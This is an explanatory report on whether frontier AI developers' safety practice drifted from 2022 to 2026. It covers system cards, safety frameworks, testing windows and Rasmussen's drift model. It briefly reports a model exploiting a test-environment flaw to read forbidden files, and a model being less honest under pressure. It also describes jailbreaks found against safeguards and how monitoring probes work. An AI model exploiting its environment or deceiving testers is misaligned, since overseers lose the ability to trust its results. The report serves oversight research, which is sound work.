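# Evidence for and against drift in frontier AI safety practice, 2022 to 2026

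## What frontier AI developers do, and promise, before releasing a model

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China also train large models. These companies' models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and a model that acts on its own could cause damage without being told to.

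Developers therefore test a model for such dangers before they release it, add safeguards, and publish an account of their findings. They built most of this practice themselves between 2022 and 2026, at first with almost no law requiring it, and a company can relax a practice it adopted voluntarily. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that organisations under cost and competitive pressure tend to drift, through many small steps that each look sensible at the time, toward the point where their practice no longer reliably prevents a serious accident. Whether frontier AI developers have drifted in this way is disputed, and the answer depends on what they used to do, what they do now and what they promised in between.

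### From the end of training to release

Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 is a convenient model to follow. The company trained a single model and brought it out in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted people and organisations. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has since succeeded it.)

In training, a model first learns from a vast body of text, and the company then shapes it into an assistant. Engineers save copies, or snapshots, during this process, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company tests several of them. One version, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", has no safeguards. Testers need it to measure the model's ability, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test even if it could answer the questions. Even the helpful-only version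 occasionally refused to answer.

The testing centers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some of these are automated. In two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test means much, since a design can pass the grader and still fail in a laboratory, and plans to stop using it. In one cybersecurity test, the model had to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

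Other tests need people, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful help or behaviour out of a model. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and another gave it 0, which indicates how rough such ratings are.

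Anthropic also ran a trial on a harmless version of the problem, in which five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

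Most of the testing took place inside the company, but some outsiders took part, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR had access to the model for ten business days and assessed whether it could take over AI research. It ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own policies, so its work was a second opinion on one capability rather than an audit.

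The company then decides which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity risk tiers, but the model did well enough that the company still added extra protection to the public version. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second AI model reviews what the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

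The decision about AI research rested on more subjective evidence. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of the automated tests, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model every day, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly the senior ones.

The developer publishes a system card along with the model, a document that reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. Anthropic's system card for this release is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released its GPT-6 Astra model. The overview has seven main points and a link to a full system card.

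Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so they depend heavily on these documents, and the companies choose what goes into them. The cards do include some unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and that an outside tester had caught it exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

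### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework guides the decision on safeguards. It is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will have a certain safeguard in place. The level of capability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold.

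Take the threshold that Anthropic calls CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed this line, and treated it as if it had. The safeguards that follow include

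- classifiers that check conversations in real time, with controls on who can get an exemption
- payments to outsiders who find holes in the safeguards, and a rapid response when someone gets around them
- security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that would let a thief run it without the company's controls.

A model reaches the next threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to creating new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short because it rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to some of the model's biology skills more tightly than it had for weaker models.

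OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High level, and also during development if the model reaches its Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to meet this standard.

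If-then commitments are attractive because a company makes them before it has a finished product to sell. But the same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results count, and words like "significantly help" give it a good deal of discretion in making that decision.

Frameworks also differ a lot between companies, so an outsider learns fairly little from knowing only that a company has one. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. All twelve include some safeguards on deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, deals with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs and has no such capability thresholds.

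### The starting point and the three rounds of promises

In 2022 and early 2023 no developer had a safety framework. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. Developers already tested their models before then, but they had no public rule, set in advance, about which test results would make them hold a model back. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), which the law firm wrote for its clients that July, described red-teaming as a practice many AI companies had already adopted.

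Developers had few written safety promises to break in 2022, and this low baseline makes it harder to judge whether their practice has since declined. Some of the failures recorded since then are visible only because companies had published rules that outsiders could check their conduct against.

The White House announced the first round of voluntary commitments, from seven companies, on 21 July 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023). *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more had signed by the end of the year. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives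 Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' promises. The companies agreed to have staff and outside experts red-team their models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber dangers, and for the ability to self-replicate. They also agreed to publish a report on every significant new release, including its safety tests, to protect unreleased model weights, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept these promises.

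The commitments had limits that matter for judging the signatories' later conduct. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies could leave dangerous-capability results out of their reports if publishing them would be irresponsible. The signatories meant the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. They did not specify any test result that would require them to withhold a model.

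The first safety frameworks filled that gap in late 2023. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023 and lists eight revisions since. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of that year. By August 2024, Google DeepMind also had a framework, and METR could compare three policies. All three included conditions for halting both development and deployment.

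In the third round, companies made promises about their frameworks to governments as well as to themselves. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists signatories from countries including the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

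That is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House text. But AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full wording, includes a provision that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and give reasons. A company that openly loosens its framework can therefore argue that it is still keeping its word. The commitments also let companies set their own thresholds, with outside input. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

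The deadline seems to have prompted many companies to publish frameworks. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) summarises an update to that scientific report. The update found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR had already counted twelve in March, so most of that growth came within weeks of the summit in France. METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

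Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count.

Developers have kept making promises, and some of these are now law. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had made a further pledge on independent audits and internal controls.

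More promises do not necessarily mean safer practice. Over the same years, developers cut the time for some tests, published some system cards late and withdrew some of their commitments. They also put stronger safeguards on their most capable models, delayed work when tests turned up dangerous abilities and let more outsiders test their models. Some changes are hard to classify either way. When Anthropic stops running a test that its models have outgrown, it may just be dropping a measurement that is no longer useful, or it may be taking the kind of small, sensible step that worried Rasmussen, depending largely on what replaces the test. The question is whether practice has loosened or tightened overall.

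## Rasmussen's account of drift and what it predicts

Rasmussen developed his ideas at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where he worked on industrial plant safety for several decades. Accident reviews at the time often named human error as a deciding factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases, and he thought this explained very little. People at work almost never follow their instructions exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, and that person was often just following established practice.

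Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, asked how established practice had come so close to disaster. He pointed to court reports on the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Chernobyl reactor and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrügge. In his reading, competitive pressure to cut costs had been moving these organisations toward an accident for some time, and the accidents were not caused by unrelated failures that happened to coincide.

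### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space enclosed by three boundaries, with current practice as a point inside it. The organisation fails economically if practice crosses the first boundary, and the workload becomes more than staff can accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of safe operation, and practice that crosses it no longer reliably prevents a serious accident. At an AI company, crossing these boundaries might mean losing too many customers to a rival, giving testers more work than they can finish before a release date, or releasing a model whose dangers the tests and safeguards no longer catch.

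Managers ask for cheaper and faster work to avoid economic failure, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the same job. Both pressures tend to move practice toward the boundary of safe operation.

Drift consists of small local adaptations. Conditions at work change from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different ways of doing things. Rasmussen compared this to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but when the cheaper and easier ones last, practice migrates steadily in one direction.

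Safety campaigns push against this drift. In Rasmussen's diagram, they hold practice at a perceived boundary short of the real one, which leaves a margin for error. He thought this worked only while the campaign kept pushing, because the pressure from costs never stops. Laws, outside testers and the memory of a recent accident can also counter the drift.

People inside an organisation may not notice the drift, particularly if the organisation has several layers of protection. When someone weakens one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Whether the weakening is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to their layers. Before the Zeebrügge accident, a shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ferry, truck companies had brought excess loads and passenger managers had let too many people aboard. Operations managers had transferred the ship to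 Zeebrügge, where the berth was different, and put its crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see the whole operation. After these changes, a single act could sink the ship. Rasmussen argued that if an extra precaution had prevented that act, another act would very likely have triggered the accident later.

Rasmussen also doubted that adding more safety margin would be enough, because people adapt to that as well. He cited research in which drivers' behaviour offset some of the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Similarly, an AI developer could test less because it has added a strong safeguard. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people working near it and let them learn to cope with it.

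### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

Three other writers described processes that people often lump together with Rasmussen's, though each would leave different evidence behind.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion on the booster rockets' rubber seals in 14 of the previous 24 missions, and that managers repeatedly waived the resulting launch constraint. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She describes how people's beliefs change, whereas Rasmussen describes the pressure that changes their behaviour. Normalization can happen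 even while procedures stay the same, if staff get used to worsening results.

Scott Snook, a former military engineer, studied a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He used the term practical drift for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in Leemann, 2011, *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). His model has three dimensions: how tightly an organisation's units depend on one another, the logic on which people act, and time. In practical drift, the written rule stays the same while the work departs from it, so someone could detect the drift by comparing the two.

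Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* explains drift into failure using the case of Alaska Airlines, where the maintenance rules themselves changed. Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in its tail wore out. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, which for Alaska meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Some of the work also fell short of the written standards. The screw recovered from the sea showed no sign of having been adequately greased when last due, and the airline's home-made tool for checking wear was far from the manufacturer's specifications. Comparing the work with the rules could have exposed those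 lapses, but not the longer intervals, which the rules had come to allow.

Each extension made sense to the people who approved it. The regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks, and Dekker says the extensions broke no rules. Technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing the figures. Dekker traces the problem to lopsided feedback. An airline can measure the time and money it saves by servicing a plane less often, but it can't easily measure how much safety it has given up, and every uneventful flight suggests it has given up none.

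This case is especially relevant to AI developers because they write most of their own safety rules. An outsider may be able to tell when a company's practice falls short of its framework. But if the company rewrites the framework as it goes, its practice can comply at every step and still end up far from where it began.

### How the margin can shrink without drift

Even a reliable finding that safety margins had shrunk would not establish that practice had drifted. Suppose that a single number could express how careful a company's practice is, with higher numbers meaning more careful, and that the boundary is the lowest number that still reliably prevents a serious accident. Then

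margin = practice − boundary.

| | Practice | Boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| After | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Change | −1 | +2 | −3 |

The company has lost half its margin, but only one of the three lost units is drift. The other two were lost because the boundary rose, as it might when the company's models become more capable. A testing routine that was ample for a model that could barely write software may be inadequate for one that can break into computer systems.

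Now suppose the company had instead improved its practice from 10 to 11. The margin would still have fallen, from 6 to 5. The company could truthfully say that its practice was more careful than ever, even though a critic would be right that it was closer to an accident.

Nobody can put AI safety practice on such a scale, and the online explainer *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes the real boundary as fuzzy and liable to move. Serious accidents are rare, so operators have few observations from which to locate it. The arithmetic is useful mainly for distinguishing the claim that developers have become less careful, which is about practice, from the claim that they are less safe, which is about the margin. Evidence for one may not support the other.

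### Five signs of drift

Taken together, Rasmussen's model and the related work suggest five things to look for in a developer's record:

1. Practice changes in many small steps, each close to what the company did before. A single large cut looks more like a decision. (There are exceptions: tightly connected systems can use up their slack and jump suddenly toward the boundary.)
2. The steps come when cost or competition presses hardest, such as when a rival is about to release a model.
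3. Practice falls below written procedure. This is weak evidence by itself, because some departure from the rules is normal everywhere. Its absence proves little either, because a company can loosen the written rules along with the practice.
4. People reinterpret warnings as normal. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA staff had seen insulating foam come off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions. Only months before the accident, NASA downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".
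5. Nobody keeps track of the total movement. Staff approve each change by comparing it with the last one, and nobody compares it with the starting point.

There is already some evidence on the last of these. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks, system cards and laws to reconstruct how a generic frontier developer controls the AI agents that write its code. The documents describe controls such as limits on what an agent can access and which commands it can run, but don't specify who writes the policies behind them. Code reviewers judge changes one at a time, and Carlucci and colleagues found no feedback on the cumulative effect. They also found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment but none that could contract it. They acknowledge that companies may have people doing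 these jobs without disclosing it, so the findings are evidence of a gap in public documents and only a reason to suspect one in practice.

### Other explanations for the same changes

If a developer shortens one test, drops another and rewrites a threshold within a year, drift would explain the changes, but so would several other causes.

The developer may have learned something, since early safety rules are partly guesswork and some will turn out to be useless or badly aimed. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that variation in how people work usually produces a "drift to success" as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. If so, the developer should be able to point to the evidence that changed its mind, and should also tighten its rules when the evidence supports doing so. Learning can save money too, so a convenient change may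 still be the result of learning.

Rasmussen's drift is an unplanned by-product of people adapting to their work. A developer that changed its promises may instead have renegotiated them openly, announcing the change and giving reasons so that governments, customers and critics could object. Drift also differs from a strategy of gradual change, in which someone chooses the outcome in advance and moves toward it in steps too small to provoke resistance. But openness about each step doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered their combined effect, since the Alaska Airlines maintenance intervals also went through committees and formal approval.

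A composition effect can make an industry look less careful even when no company has changed. If two developers each score 10 for their practice and a third enters the market at 4, the average falls from 10 to 8. The lower average still matters to the public, who face the risk from all three. But it calls for a different remedy than drift does, because strengthening the first two companies' commitment would do little about the newcomer.

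Finally, rising capability may have moved the boundary. If so, a company that runs the same tests for three years could lose most of its margin without drifting.

These explanations can all be true at once. A new competitor may put more pressure on an older company, which then finds good technical reasons to drop an expensive test just as its models become more dangerous.

### Barkett and colleagues on AI companies

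*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI developers. It compares AI companies with the organisations behind three disasters: the Challenger accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It finds four mechanisms in the earlier cases and argues that all four are at work in AI.

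- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction. The burden of proof gradually shifts, until people who want to wait must show that going ahead is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. A model that passes its tests and causes no visible harm seems to vindicate both the model and the tests.
- Structural secrecy keeps important information from the people who could act on it. Nobody needs to hide anything, because the division of labour between safety teams, product teams and executives can be enough.
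- Erosion of independent oversight leaves companies checking themselves. At Boeing, the company's own employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

Their account is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to support the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted at AI companies, but three date from 2018 or earlier, well before companies had any settled practice for releasing frontier models. The word "erosion" also fits poorly, because oversight hardly existed in 2022. They themselves describe AI governance as embryonic, and a young industry that has never had strong regulators is in a different position from one whose regulators have grown too friendly. Their point about self-certification is stronger because it doesn't depend on that history.

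Barkett and colleagues chose the three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They say the cases can show how the mechanisms operate but not how often those mechanisms lead to failure. An organisation that worked under the same pressures for thirty years without an accident would not be among the cases.

For wider support they cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which they say found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. The review is weaker evidence than that suggests. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for papers that mentioned the normalization of deviance or of risk, and narrowed 147 results to 33 papers on high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail. Papers selected for discussing a phenomenon will tend to report it. Most of the 33 were conceptual or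 relied on secondary data, such as accident reports, and only one person coded the texts. Sedlar and colleagues call the resulting framework preliminary and untested. The review shows that specialists in many industries find the concept useful and often explain it by production pressure and the lack of bad consequences. It doesn't measure how common the process is or how often it leads to harm.

Barkett and colleagues accept that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of companies' safety frameworks are consistent with the normalization of deviance, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To help separate the two, they propose checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest normalization. They also expect normalization to make the policies' wording more permissive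 over time and to entrench provisions that let a company adjust to its rivals, whereas learning should qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds.

This improves on collecting worrying anecdotes, partly because the revision histories are public. However, the timing will often be ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI released major models two days apart in September 2026, and when releases are that close together, almost any revision will fall near a competitive event. A new model also brings new safety information, so both explanations can predict a change in the same week. And Rasmussen's cost pressure is constant, so practice could drift without any event to trigger it.

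The direction of a policy change therefore matters as well as its timing. A company appears to be learning if it loosens its rules after reassuring results and tightens them after alarming ones, but drifting if it finds a technical reason to loosen them whatever the results. This test applies only to written policy, so it would miss a team that kept its policy intact but spent less time carrying it out.

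### The hindsight objection

Barkett and colleagues also concede that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure it predicts. This is the most serious difficulty with this family of ideas. Investigators can look back after an accident and find drift, but as long as no accident happens, a believer can always say that it hasn't happened yet. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker and Pruchnicki, 2014) describes periods of gradually rising risk that the people involved essentially don't recognise, and it is hard to see what they could observe that would count against such a risk.

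*Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes a related point from Dekker, that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Investigators who study only accidents will find departures every time and may wrongly conclude that they were the cause. Without an accident to work back from, researchers hardly know where to look. *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience* (Grotan, 2011) takes up Le Coze's observation that the clues are then fuzzier or missing altogether. It describes practical drift and the normalization of deviance as powerful metaphors, though a metaphor can help people understand a failure without being able to predict one.

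A clean safety record doesn't show that there has been no drift. Lofquist argues in *The art of measuring nothing* that in civil aviation, where accidents are extremely rare, measuring "nothing happening" does not reveal whether safety is eroding. The same applies to an AI developer that has never had a catastrophe.

Safety researchers have replied to the objection in two main ways. One is to work out the boundary in advance. Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants use predictive risk analysis to set out the assumptions under which a plant is safe, and Rasmussen wanted operators to keep checking that those assumptions still held. For example, they can discover that a backup pump no longer gets its scheduled inspection before the reactor overheats. He acknowledged that finding the boundary for less structured work was still a research problem. AI development is surely work of this kind, although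 capability thresholds are an early attempt to define a boundary in advance.

The other reply is to ask people who are close to the work but don't share the organisation's habits. Wiig et al., in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, propose that hospitals ask patients and their families. Inquiries into English maternity services found similar failures recurring despite warnings from families and staff, so some people had seen the danger in time. Outside testers and departing employees might play this role for AI companies, though they see only part of the work and have their own views.

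The Alaska Airlines case suggests that a claim of drift can be tested without waiting for an accident. The greasing intervals were on paper years before the crash, and anyone who compared them could have seen that they had grown roughly eightfold, though nobody could easily have known how much longer the screw would last. The claim that an AI developer's practice has moved in a certain direction under pressure can likewise be checked, and it can turn out to be false. It would be evidence against drift if the developer kept its testing time and safeguards steady through a run of rival releases, or tightened its rules as readily as it loosened them. The claim that a developer is close to the boundary of safe operation is separate and much harder to check.

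## How long and how thoroughly models are tested before release

Testing time is the easiest part of safety practice to quantify, and reports that it has shrunk are among the best-known evidence that developers have become less careful. How much is lost when testing is shortened depends on what testers do with the time.

Much of pre-release testing goes into getting a model to show what it can do, since refusals and poor prompting can both hide its abilities. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, well below the expert score of 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The model's real ability is presumably somewhere in between,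 and testers need time with a helpful-only version to find out where.

Testers also need to repeat their tests, because a model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had OpenAI's models attack a simulated corporate network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and its predecessor in 2 of 10. At those rates, if each model had made only one attempt, there is a 38 percent chance that both would have succeeded or both would have failed.

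The company then has to fix what the testers found and test again. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The best one let an attacker complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and tried the same attack again, and it no longer worked at all. But AISI found new jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more.

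### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and found that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023. One person told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Someone involved in testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, called the rush reckless.

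The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also summarises two complaints from the newspaper's sources about the tests themselves. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to see how much they could help with something like a biological weapon, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, versions saved before training was finished, which a former technical employee considered bad practice.

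OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning tests.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also reported the story, but all of this coverage is based on one investigation. That investigation had eight sources, a respectable number for a report on a secretive company. Its comparison between GPT-4 and later models is rougher than it looks in the headlines, because "up to six months" is the longest any tester had with GPT-4, while "just days" is closer to the shortest for its successors. METR had 15 days with o3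 and the smaller o4-mini by OpenAI's count, and three weeks by its own. GPT-4's outside experts also did much of their probing by hand, while later testers could start from existing tests.

That last point applies to dangers someone has already thought of, which ready-made tests can measure quickly. But the person who described GPT-4's testing was talking about dangers that took two months to discover.

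### One week for GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had hurried the tests of GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. This was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, and the testers had one week to complete the evaluations. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a July 2024 article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team had felt pressed to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

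A representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed that they had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with the company's leaders that they would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

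OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), by contrast, reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on the model from early March to late June, starting with 10 people on an early version and ending with 65 on near-final ones. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers dealt largely with the model's speech features, some of which OpenAI held back at launch, while the rushed week was for tests of catastrophic risks. A company can therefore truthfully report months of testing even if it spent only days on the most important tests.

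### Testing windows from 2022 to 2026

Companies rarely disclose how long their own staff spend testing a model, so most known figures are for outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the public figures up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the list quotes the original documents. The table combines this list with the press reports and later system cards. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

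| Model | Release | Testers and time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Up to six months | Press report |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Outside experts, recruited from August 2022; length of access not stated | Company statement |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Outside groups, "a number of weeks" | Company statement |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers, about ten weeks before launch | Inferred from company statement |
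| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Preparedness evaluations, one week | Press report, confirmed by an OpenAI representative |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR, 6 days | Tester statement |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR, about one week | Tester statement |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR, 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | Company statement |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Staff and outside groups, "just days" | Press report |
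| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR, 15 days or three weeks | Company and tester statements, respectively |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR, three weeks | Tester statement |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | AISI, access seven days before launch | Company statement |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR, two weeks | Tester statement |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI, 8 days; CAISI, one week | Company statement |
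| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI, 3 working days; CAISI, one week | Company statement |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days | Company statement |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations, over a month | Company statement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | METR, ten business days | Company statement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | AISI, "limited amount of testing time" | Company statement |

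The big drop in testing time came between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024, and there has been no steady decline since. METR's time with OpenAI's models went from six days to seven, then to at least 15, then to three weeks, then down to two weeks. These changes don't fit Rasmussen's model, which predicts small steps in one direction. AISI's time with Anthropic's models looks worse, falling to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Most testing times are unpublished, so the real pattern could be better or worse.

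Most of the testing windows are short by the only official standard available. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for the majority of serious risks and testing methods. Of the later windows in the table, only the GPT-5.6 red-teaming clearly lasted that long. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release but spent only three weeks evaluating it.

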